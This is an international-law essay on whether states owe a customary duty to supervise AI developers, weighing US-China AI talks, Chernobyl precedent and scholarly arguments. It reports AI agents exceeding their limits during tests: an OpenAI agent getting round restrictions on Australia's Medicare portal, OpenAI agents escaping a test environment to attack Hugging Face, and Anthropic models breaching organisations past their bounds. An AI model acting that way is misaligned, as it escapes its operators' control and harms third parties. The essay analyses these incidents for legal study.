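American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first session of a new series of talks in September 2026, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their announcements, which ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out side by side, are almost identical; the main difference is that the White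 House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China wrote "AI". Neither government described the dialogue or the channel as legally required.

Even so, the planned channel resembles the part of the prevention duty that requires a state to notify the countries its projects put at risk. It is narrower because it deals with incidents, so a warning might come only after something had gone wrong. It also covers only the United States and China. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and reached hospitals in China and Brazil, Brazil would have no right to a warning under this arrangement.

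On 10 November, Bessent described broader aims, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release is closer to prevention than an alert after an accident is. But he gave political reasons for the dialogue, citing shared risks, the danger of misunderstanding and "the responsibilities of leadership".

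A week later, the US and Chinese governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an unintended cyberattack by an AI system that puts a hospital out of action.

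If either government did require companies to report incidents so that it could warn the other, that law would be better evidence of an international obligation than California's. The obligation would still exist only between those two countries, so others could not rely on it. The International Law Commission accepts that a customary rule can form among only a few states, and in 1960 the ICJ recognised one between Portugal and India over passage to Portuguese enclaves. Years of reliable warnings might create a similar rule for AI incidents if both governments came to regard the warnings as a legal duty.

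Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

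An unwritten agreement can still be evidence of what states accept as law, but only if both governments describe it in much the same way. Here one government announced a fairly specific limit and the other announced a general aim. Bessent also said "should", where a legal claim would need "must". A country's army could respect this limit completely while its civilian laboratories trained models with no safeguards.

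On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a notable change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would hold American companies back. KJZZ reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. In early December the presidents were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The same article describes slow progress on a memorandum about preventing military accidents, although the two armed forces already have regular working groups on the subject. An agreement on AI training may well be harder, since each side would have to reveal something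 about its most valuable technology.

### What treaty-making can prove

Lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from the fact that states are negotiating a treaty. The states may be writing down a rule they already accept, or helping a new one to form. They may equally want a treaty because they think no rule yet binds them.

The ICJ faced this problem in 2007 in the Diallo case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Guinea cited the many treaties that protect foreign investors as evidence that custom on protecting shareholders had changed. The Court replied that these treaties had created special regimes and that their existence "could equally show the contrary". States might have written the protections into treaties because custom did not provide them.

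Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, a treaty rule can reflect custom if the treaty codified an existing rule, if the negotiations completed one that was already emerging, or if states later generally followed the treaty rule and accepted it as law. But a rule may appear in many treaties without being custom.

For AI, the sceptical reading is strongest against detailed rules. If governments negotiated a treaty requiring a licence for every training run above a certain amount of computing power, it would probably be because custom contained no such requirement. The negotiation would be much weaker evidence against the general duty to prevent significant harm, because states often use treaties to add detail to duties they already have. In the preamble to the 1992 UN climate convention, states recalled that each of them is responsible for ensuring that activities under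 its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of others, and they then created new obligations in the treaty. The ICJ later held that the customary duty continued to apply alongside the climate treaties.

The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes most research and development, but the reasons are also unclear. Some governments may have thought international law should not regulate research, while others may have thought only that a human-rights convention was the wrong place to do it.

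A state's refusal to negotiate new AI rules is little evidence that it rejects existing customary duties. VOA reports that Trump declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also said that "we have to be careful". An American lawyer might present this as a rejection of every international limit on AI. A lawyer for an injured state could reply that Trump was rejecting new rules and had said nothing about existing ones. The statement is also too vague for the persistent objector rule, which requires a clear objection to a particular rule.

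A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for a fair global system of AI governance, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). This does not show what duties China thinks it already has to its neighbours, because a government can want a new system and still accept that existing law applies in the meantime.

Governments that want an AI treaty can influence how a court later reads it. If they argue for it by saying that international law currently places no limits on dangerous training runs, a state that stays outside the treaty could quote them in its defence. That defence would be much harder to make if the treaty's preamble recalled an existing duty to prevent harm, as the climate convention's preamble does.

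## How states reacted when AI agents caused incidents abroad

In 2026, governments had several occasions to accuse another state of acting unlawfully over incidents caused by AI agents. Such a protest would have been strong evidence of custom. In the case with the fullest public record, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia directed its loud public complaints at the company and treated the incident as a problem for Australian law. This response does not support a customary duty on AI, but it is only weak evidence against one, because the harm was minor and Australia would have had a poor claim against the United States anyway.

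### The Medicare intrusion

In June 2026 OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent got around the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. The intrusion took place on 18 June US time, which was early morning on 19 June in Canberra. Some press reports, including KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), put it in July, but the transcript in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) gives the month as June.

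The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. KBIA reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been made public. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the intrusion angered ministers at least as much as the intrusion itself. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing past misbehaviour by its models, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by emailing a public mailbox for tips about security weaknesses. The agency's staff found the message the next afternoon. Information Age reports that the prime minister's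 office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of it until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

### To whom Australia complained

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the matter with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while both were in New York for the UN General Assembly. He told reporters on 24 September, Australian time, that he had expressed "Australia's extreme concern", that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and that the way it had done so was unacceptable. He added that there would "obviously be legal consequences".

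Albanese had met President Trump that week but declined to say whether he had raised the breach, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*. Press coverage of the case mentions no Australian complaint to Washington about American legal responsibility. Australia may have complained in private, but the International Law Commission doubts that confidential conduct can contribute to a customary rule until someone reveals it.

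Trump said that day that he and President Xi Jinping of China agreed no new controls on AI were needed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Australia PM criticizes OpenAI over security breach*. He was not responding to Australia, and his view on new controls does not show what the United States already owes a country that an American company's agent has broken into.

Marles came closest to criticising the host state. He called the incident "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards and without guardrails in place". Governments would normally impose guardrails, so an American official could have heard this as a complaint about American regulation, although Marles didn't name a country or a legal rule.

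A month later, Australia was less reticent about foreign states. Its cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, said that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). The difference is legally sound. Linking hackers to a state suggests that the state may be behind them, whereas Cory Alpert, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, points out in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the Medicare intrusion.

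Politics may also explain Australia's response. Alpert expected it to reflect Australia's trust in the United States as an ally and OpenAI's importance to American power. Australia had already annoyed the United States by banning social media for children under 16, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). It may not have wanted another dispute over an American technology company. Without a statement from the Australian government, it is impossible to tell how much each consideration mattered.

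### Would Australia have had a claim?

A claim under the Corfu Channel duty would probably have failed because the duty covers only activity that a state knows about. There is no public evidence that the US government knew what the agent was doing in June. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for almost two months, by which time it was over, and Australia's security agencies had missed it too. Even a rule that covered what a government should have known would not help much, since it's hard to see what would have alerted American officials to one test among what OpenAI described as billions of training and evaluation runs.

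The prevention duty applies only where there is a risk of significant harm, and Albanese called the incident's direct implications "minor". The agent had copied information without doing physical damage, so the harm also fell outside the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention. Australia has never clearly accepted a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace, so it would have had to go beyond its own stated view of the law to accuse the United States of a breach.

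Australia could have made a more ambitious claim, because under the ICJ's climate opinion a risk can trigger the prevention duty before any harm occurs. It could have argued that the United States let a company connect an agent without the usual safeguards to the internet, where it might have entered a hospital's systems as easily as a statistics portal. It could have added that no American rule required the company to warn its victims abroad. Albanese seemed to have the wider danger in mind when he said that "in other areas there might be more serious implications".

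In October, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for its agents' access to government sites, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and conceded that reporting was voluntary for now. Company testimony is not state practice, but it helps to show what the United States had left unregulated, which an injured state would need to prove.

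This claim would still depend on extending the prevention duty to software, which is disputed. A cautious government lawyer might well have advised against making it over a breach that hurt nobody. Because the circumstances hardly called for a protest, Australia's silence about American responsibility doesn't show that it thinks host states have no duty to other states to supervise AI developers.

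### What Australia did instead

The government set up a taskforce to investigate. Its questions were about Australian law: whether anyone had committed a crime, whether to refer the matter to the police, and whether the "legal regime we have in place is fit for purpose" (quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Marles said the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken.

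No prosecution followed. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. An international claim would not have depended on a prosecution, because a state can breach its own duties even if no company commits a crime.

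On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its departments and security agencies. Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce a bill in parliament in 2027. The obligations it is considering for developers include keeping their systems secure during development as well as deployment, allowing independent evaluation of their models, and rapidly notifying the Australian government of incidents.

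For an international lawyer, the review's most interesting recommendation is a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Bot Mutiny, it would cover a developer whose model does harm if the developer had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent it. This is very close to the due diligence standard, which also requires reasonable steps. But the offence would bind companies rather than states, and the review only asked departments to consider it.

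In these plans, as in the EU's AI Act, a government uses its own law to protect its own people from foreign models. The plans are evidence that Australia thinks developers can and should take precautions and that existing arrangements failed, but not that it thinks international law already required the United States to impose those precautions. They would be much better evidence of that view if the Australian offence also covered developers in Australia whose models did damage abroad, and if ministers said that Australia owed other countries such protection. The recommendations, as Bot Mutiny quotes them, do not address that case.

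The government has published the recommendations but not the review itself, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Any advice in the review on the responsibility of the United States therefore remains confidential.

### Intrusions into private companies

The Medicare breach came to light because of another incident a month later. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then began the wider review that uncovered the Australian intrusion, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

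The Hugging Face attack was far larger than the Medicare one, but it is less useful as evidence of custom. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so an attack on it by another American company's agents is mainly a domestic dispute. Neither the Corfu Channel duty nor the prevention duty applies to harm that stays inside the host state. Hugging Face also has French founders, a Paris office and users around the world. France or another country could have a complaint, but it would first have to show that the agents damaged systems or exposed data on its territory.

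Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed breaches of their own. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. Alpert writes that some of these attacks went on for hours after Anthropic's logs showed that the target was out of bounds. This would matter in a claim about due diligence because it suggests that the company had the information it needed to stop sooner, but it would not show that the US government had that information.

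The legal analysis of each of these breaches begins with where the victim was. A breach of an American organisation by an American company's agent raises no question between states, however badly the company behaved. If the victim was abroad, its government can react only if it finds out. If the developer announces the breach without naming the victim's country, that government may not know it has anything to complain about, so governments' silence about such a breach cannot count as acceptance.

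Companies currently control much of the information about these incidents. Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion because OpenAI reviewed its records and chose to report what it found. In the same month, the United States and China announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, whereas Australia, a close American ally, had received OpenAI's report through a mailbox for members of the public.

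### When a government runs the test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran evaluations in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. This differs legally from the Medicare case because the British state ran the tests. The first question is whether the agents' actions are attributable to Britain. A complaining state needs to ask whether Britain neglected to prevent someone else's conduct only if attribution fails.

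Attribution should be fairly easy. The institute is part of a government department, so its acts are those of the state. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. That would weaken a British defence that nobody told the agents to do what they did, although the rule does not fit exactly, because an AI agent is not an official. It may be simpler to treat the agent as equipment. When a navy fires a test missile that veers off course, the firing is still the navy's act. Similarly, a government that connects an agent to the internet is responsible for connecting it.

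Even when an agent's actions are attributed to Britain, states disagree about whether Britain broke any rule. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, said he saw no specific rule in current law against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means, short of prohibited intervention. On that view, Britain would not be in breach if the agent entered a foreign server without permission and did little damage. In 2019 France's armed forces ministry took nearly the opposite position, that a state's cyberattack on French systems violates French sovereignty. If an agent in a British test entered a server in Lyon, the two governments could agree on the facts but disagree about whether Britain had acted unlawfully.

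Britain's doubts about due diligence in cyberspace would not help it in such a dispute, because they concern whether a state must stop other people's operations. A state must respect other states' rights in its own operations either way. A foreign protest about the institute's tests would also concern Britain's own conduct, so it would provide little evidence on whether governments must supervise private companies, where most frontier training takes place.

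### Chernobyl and the meaning of silence

Lawyers have debated how to interpret affected states' silence after cross-border harm since a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Radioactive material spread over much of Europe, and governments restricted the sale of milk, vegetables and meat. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. No affected state brought a claim against the Soviet Union, although several reserved the right to do so.

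The harm was physical, widespread and traceable to a single site, so if the prevention duty had any practical force, this was surely an occasion to invoke it. The lack of claims is therefore much harder to dismiss than Australia's silence about the United States.

A sceptic would say that, after Chernobyl, governments did not believe the Soviet Union owed them anything under customary law. West Germany compensated its own farmers for produce they couldn't sell and did not make the Soviet Union pay. The sceptic might add that if states would not enforce the duty to prevent cross-border harm after the worst nuclear accident in history, they probably regard it as a principle to cite in speeches and preambles. The sceptic would expect the same after an AI accident.

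But states had practical reasons not to sue over Chernobyl, whatever they thought of the law. The Soviet Union had not joined the treaties on nuclear liability or accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, so there was no obvious place to bring a claim. Countries with their own reactors may not have wanted a precedent that neighbours could later use against them. Part of the economic loss came from food restrictions that each government had chosen to impose, and Moscow could have argued that some of these were excessive. In the Lotus case of 1927, the ICJ's predecessor held that the rarity of prosecutions showed only that states had often abstained from them, not that they felt obliged to. By the same reasoning, a state that doesn't sue may still believe it has the right to.

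Canada's experience suggests that the practical reasons mattered. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million. Canada could rely on a treaty that makes states liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground, although it also invoked general principles of international law. It was evidently willing to seek compensation from Moscow when a clear rule made success likely. But the case is also consistent with doubts about whether custom requires compensation, so it does not fully answer the sceptic.

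Governments did object to the Soviet Union's failure to share information promptly about Chernobyl. At their Tokyo summit in May 1986, the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, declared that every country is responsible for promptly providing full information about nuclear accidents that could affect others. They said that each of their countries "accepts that responsibility" and that the Soviet Union had not met it. Within five months, states adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union joined. "Responsibility" is a looser word than "obligation", and the new treaty could mean that custom had contained no such duty before. Still, the leaders told another state that it had failed to do something it should have done.

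The ICJ declared the duty to prevent cross-border harm part of international law in 1996, ten years after the accident, and has repeatedly reaffirmed it since. The lack of claims after the accident may show that states were unsure whether custom entitled them to compensation, but it did not stop the Court from recognising a duty to take precautions. A lack of claims after the AI incidents of 2026 should not rule out that duty either, particularly as those incidents did far less damage.

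Many of the reasons for silence in 1986 also apply to AI. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. Allies depend on American models, and governments that hope to build an AI industry may not want strict duties for host states. Some governments could therefore believe that the duty exists and still say nothing after a serious incident. Silence is thus poor evidence against the duty. But even if these reasons explain the silence, anyone who claims that custom already covers AI still needs to point to governments that have said so.

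In 1986 and in 2026, governments objected strongly to late notice. The G7 leaders criticized the state where the accident happened, while Albanese criticized the company that ran the agent. If, after a more serious AI incident, a government told the host state that it had a legal duty to prevent the harm or give warning, that would be the first direct evidence from an incident that the duty extends to AI. The host state's answer would be just as important, because if it replied that it had taken reasonable steps, it would be accepting that it had to take them.

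## Scholars' arguments that the duty reaches AI development, and the objections

No government is known to have responded to the AI incidents of 2026 by saying that the host state owed other states a legal duty to supervise the developer. Some scholars argue that such a duty exists, and that it applies while a company is still building a system and experts dispute the danger. Their argument about timing is fairly convincing, because if the prevention duty covers a kind of harm, a state must act before that harm happens. Their argument that the duty covers most of the harm AI might do is less convincing. Their human-rights arguments also support protection for people in the host state more strongly than for people abroad.

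### Old duties and a new technology

In *‘Handle with Care’*, Coco and Dias (2024) argue directly from existing duties, as they did for cyberspace. They wrote the chapter in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so their examples are facial recognition, disinformation and autonomous weapons.

Scholars who argue that the duty reaches AI development start from the premise that international obligations apply regardless of the technology involved, and that neither the Corfu Channel duty nor the prevention duty is limited to environmental harm. They argue that AI systems can cause the kinds of harm these duties cover and are well known to fail in ways their makers do not expect. On this view, a state cannot plead ignorance and must take care over the design, development and deployment of AI on its territory.

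The premise that existing rules can apply to new technology is sound. In its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, the ICJ applied the existing rules on force and armed conflict to nuclear weapons, although many of those rules predated them. But a rule that applies to any technology may still cover only some kinds of harm. If the prevention duty covers only environmental harm, then it covers only the environmental harm from AI development.

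The argument therefore depends heavily on how far the prevention duty extends. Coco and Dias trace the duty to disputes about weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, long before governments worried about the global environment. Their examples of non-physical harm are lost revenue from a boundary settlement, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating a population. These examples are thin support because the first comes from one judge's separate opinion, and anxiety and relocation usually follow from a physical danger. Coco and Dias also cite a 1936 treaty against broadcasts that incite war, but states may have needed that treaty because custom did not cover propaganda. Brunnée points out on Völkerrechtsblog that every ICJ judgment on the prevention duty has concerned environmental impacts.

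Coco and Dias also make it too easy to show that a state knew of a danger. In one of their examples, a government lets companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad that the software was never trained to recognise. The government should have known about that specific defect, but general awareness that AI is unpredictable is much weaker evidence of knowledge. As UNIDIR notes, the ICJ held in Corfu Channel that a state does not know of harmful acts merely because their source is on its territory. If general awareness were enough, every state with an AI company would always meet the knowledge requirement, and the requirement would add nothing to the Corfu Channel duty.

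The prevention duty avoids this difficulty because a risk is enough to trigger it and because a state has to keep up with the science. For dangerous uses, such as AI that controls systems in a nuclear plant, Coco and Dias conclude that even the slightest chance of a malfunction requires the utmost care during development.

But they also hold that a state breaches these duties only after harm occurs. It breaches the Corfu Channel duty only when somebody infringes another state's rights, and the prevention duty only when it also fails to compensate the victim. On this view, a neighbouring state could say that the host state owed it care during training, but could not claim a breach until harm occurred.

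This view has some support as applied to the Corfu Channel duty, because the ICJ held in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. For the prevention duty, the Court's 2025 climate opinion seems to have superseded Coco and Dias's view, because the Court said that an act can be wrongful whether or not it causes harm. Their condition about compensation is also hard to reconcile with the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, under which taking too few precautions is already a breach.

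### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere from aircraft. No state has deployed it, and it might disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer. Lawyers who study it, like those who study AI, therefore have to ask whether a duty to prevent harm can restrict a technology that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

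Sulyok (2025) argues in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* that it can. In her view, the prevention duty requires states to act against a foreseeable risk of harm as well as to repair harm, and a state can breach the first requirement before anyone suffers damage. Some forms of solar geoengineering carry a foreseeable risk of significant harm abroad, so the duty already limits what states may do with them.

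How strict those limits are depends on how states and their lawyers read the duty, and Sulyok sets out three readings:

- **A ban.** States must give up the technology for as long as they can't exclude harm abroad with certainty.
- **Built-in safeguards.** States may develop it if they meet legal conditions, such as impact assessment and disclosure, as they go.
- **Side effects only.** States may go ahead as long as they take steps to limit the damage and deal with whatever harm follows.

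Sulyok rejects the side-effects reading because it would remove almost all of the forward-looking part of the duty. That reading would suit AI especially badly because it relies on repairing harm afterwards. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars have worked out far less about compensation and liability for AI harm than about preventing it, particularly when the harm crosses borders.

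Sulyok thinks there are strong arguments for reading the duty as a ban on deployment, but that reading goes too far. Due diligence requires reasonable efforts, whereas a duty to exclude all harm with certainty would in effect require a guarantee. In its 2021 guidelines on the atmosphere, the International Law Commission wrote that geoengineering projects "should be conducted with prudence and caution", and it called for full disclosure and impact assessments. This approach is much closer to reading the duty as a requirement to adopt safeguards.

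That reading is even easier to defend for AI than for solar geoengineering, which alters the weather in other countries even when it works as intended. Most of the harm people fear from AI comes from failure or misuse, and safeguards can make both less likely.

Sulyok acknowledges that no court has yet found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty where no harm had occurred. The nearest case concerns Costa Rica's road, where the ICJ found only a procedural breach. The climate opinion, issued two months after her article, supports her on timing.

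The comparison does much less to show that the duty covers AI, because changes in rainfall are environmental harm by any definition. Sulyok argues that states can't escape the duty by inventing a separate "law of technology", because the duty comes from an older principle that the ICJ applied to sea mines in Corfu Channel. Her case would hold without that argument, but a case about software would not. She also cites the banned practices in the EU's AI Act as a precedent for banning a technology, but the EU adopted those bans under its own powers, so they don't show that custom requires such bans.

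### Research and deployment

Sulyok leaves open whether research into solar geoengineering requires as much care as deployment. The EU, the United States and China fund research without openly supporting deployment. In December 2024 the EU's chief scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments, which would not cover computer modelling. This distinction depends on whether an activity affects the outside world, regardless of whether it is called research.

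If governments drew the same line for AI, much of what companies call research would fall on the riskier side. Training a model on isolated computers is like modelling the climate, but connecting an agent to the internet is more like an outdoor experiment. During tests, OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal and Hugging Face. A government that exempted all research and development from its rules would exempt the stage at which these intrusions happened.

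Governments have restricted risky research before anyone was hurt. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman 2021) describes the 1975 Asilomar conference, where more than a hundred biologists agreed on guidelines for gene-splicing. They matched containment to the estimated risk and deferred experiments they weren't sure they could contain. Many countries soon turned the guidelines into laws or conditions for funding. This shows that governments can regulate at the research stage, but not that they felt they owed it to other states. Chesterman also doubts that AI researchers could repeat the exercise, because AI developers compete, whereas nearly all the biologists worked at public institutions and trusted one another to respect a moratorium.

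Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions expressly requires states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon to review whether it would be lawful. The conventions also require states to ensure respect for the law of war, and *Military AI and Common Article 1* (Opinio Juris, 2026) sets out the argument that this duty covers military AI from the design stage onwards.

The absence of such a rule for civilian AI doesn't by itself exempt civilian research from the prevention duty, though a host state might argue that it shows states left such research free. The ICJ has already said that a state must check for a risk of significant harm before a project begins. If the duty covers AI harm, a training run that creates such a risk has no obvious exemption.

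### Is precaution binding?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, are concerned with human extinction. They argue as follows:

1. AI may threaten humanity's survival, although scientists disagree about how likely this is and even about whether the threat exists.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers public health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
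3. The principle obliges states to act and does not merely permit them to.
4. The right to life, which is customary law, requires states to protect people from threats to life, including threats that private companies create. Precaution applies here too, so the threat need not be certain.
5. The state owes this protection to people abroad when the threat comes from its territory.

They conclude that states must regulate the development of AI.

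Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. Druzin and colleagues give a fair account of the dispute over the principle's legal status. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making precaution part of custom.

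The climate opinion has since made precaution part of due diligence for the environment, so it is now hard to dismiss there, but it remains contested in other fields. In the 1990s WTO dispute over hormone-treated beef, the United States argued that precaution was an "approach" and not a principle of customary law. If a wider customary rule forms, the United States could cite that argument as an early objection.

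Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires action or only excuses it. The ICJ's rule against disregarding plausible signs of risk, which it took from the law of the sea tribunal, supports the view that precaution requires action. In Tătar v. Romania, the European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess an industrial hazard seriously.

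Other authorities permit precautions but don't require them. WTO rules let a government restrict imports provisionally when the evidence on health is insufficient, and it may rely in good faith on a "qualified and respected" minority of scientists. These rules might help a country that kept out a foreign AI model defend itself against a trade complaint, but they don't help a country that wants the host state to regulate the model's developer.

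Even as a binding rule, precaution only governs how a state treats uncertain evidence about a harm it already has to prevent. If the duty to prevent harm doesn't cover software, precaution can't extend it to software. Druzin and colleagues therefore must rely on the right to life for a duty that covers AI.

### The right to life and people abroad

The right to life suits the argument for a duty covering AI development because it applies whether fumes or software would cause the deaths. It also applies to threats that no human causes. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a natural disaster triggered a state's duty to protect life, and Druzin and colleagues infer that an AI system outside human control would too. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights (the ICCPR), says that states must address reasonably foreseeable threats to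 life and can violate the right even if nobody dies. As customary law, the right would also bind China, which has signed but not ratified the ICCPR.

It is less clear that the right to life covers a danger as disputed as extinction. Some of the European cases that Druzin and colleagues cite involved a rubbish tip and a reservoir near people's homes, both local and well-understood dangers. To show that a threat need not be imminent, they cite Daniel Billy v. Australia (2022), in which the committee considered a rise in sea level 10 to 15 years away. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. When the committee endorsed precaution under the right to life, it was addressing environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development.

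Druzin and colleagues also extend a state's duties from people at home to people abroad too quickly. They rely on a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible when activities in its territory cause significant damage to people outside it. They say this "clearly" applies to any threat to life, although the opinion was about the environment. Coco and Dias more cautiously say that a state's duty not to violate human rights "arguably" reaches people abroad if the state has functional control over their enjoyment of those rights.

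The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in April 2024. Six young people in Portugal had sued Portugal and 32 other countries over climate change. The Court held that the effects of the other countries' emissions did not bring the applicants within those countries' jurisdiction. The United States has long maintained that the ICCPR does not apply outside its territory. Because the courts are divided and the United States, one of the main AI host states, is opposed, a customary duty to protect the lives of people in other countries from AI would be hard to prove.

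This problem largely disappears when the risk is extinction. A model that could kill everyone could kill the host state's own citizens, whom the state already has to protect under the right to life. Whatever it did to protect them would protect foreigners too. The problem returns when the harm falls mainly abroad, such as when an agent shuts down hospitals in a poorer country. In those cases the right to life gives neighbours the least protection, and they also can't rely on the host state's self-interest.

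### A danger without an agreed probability

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, but there is no agreement on what that probability is for AI. Druzin and colleagues report a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey predates today's models, and the researchers' answers don't show how likely they thought such a catastrophe was.

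Lawyers and officials also disagree. Kelly (2025), in *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, considers the biggest risk to be the arrival of artificial general intelligence that its developers aren't ready to contain, but acknowledges that some people think it improbable. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The Chamber of Progress, an American technology industry group, dismissed such scenarios as "speculative fiction" when it opposed a California safety bill in 2024.

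There is much more agreement about smaller harms. Druzin and colleagues note that experts generally accept that some uses of AI are risky, and by late 2026 several developers had disclosed break-ins by their own models. Partnership on AI, an AI policy non-profit, still wants more research on the risks of AI agents, and in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* it names the International AI Safety Reports, a series of expert assessments, as one way to do this.

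The law can be applied without a numerical estimate of risk, but a host government may not simply choose the scientists whose views it prefers. A post from Columbia Law School notes that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has said due diligence does not depend largely on a state's discretion. In a resolution on areas beyond national jurisdiction, the Institut de Droit International (2025) called scientific knowledge "indispensable" to deciding objectively what counts as a risk.

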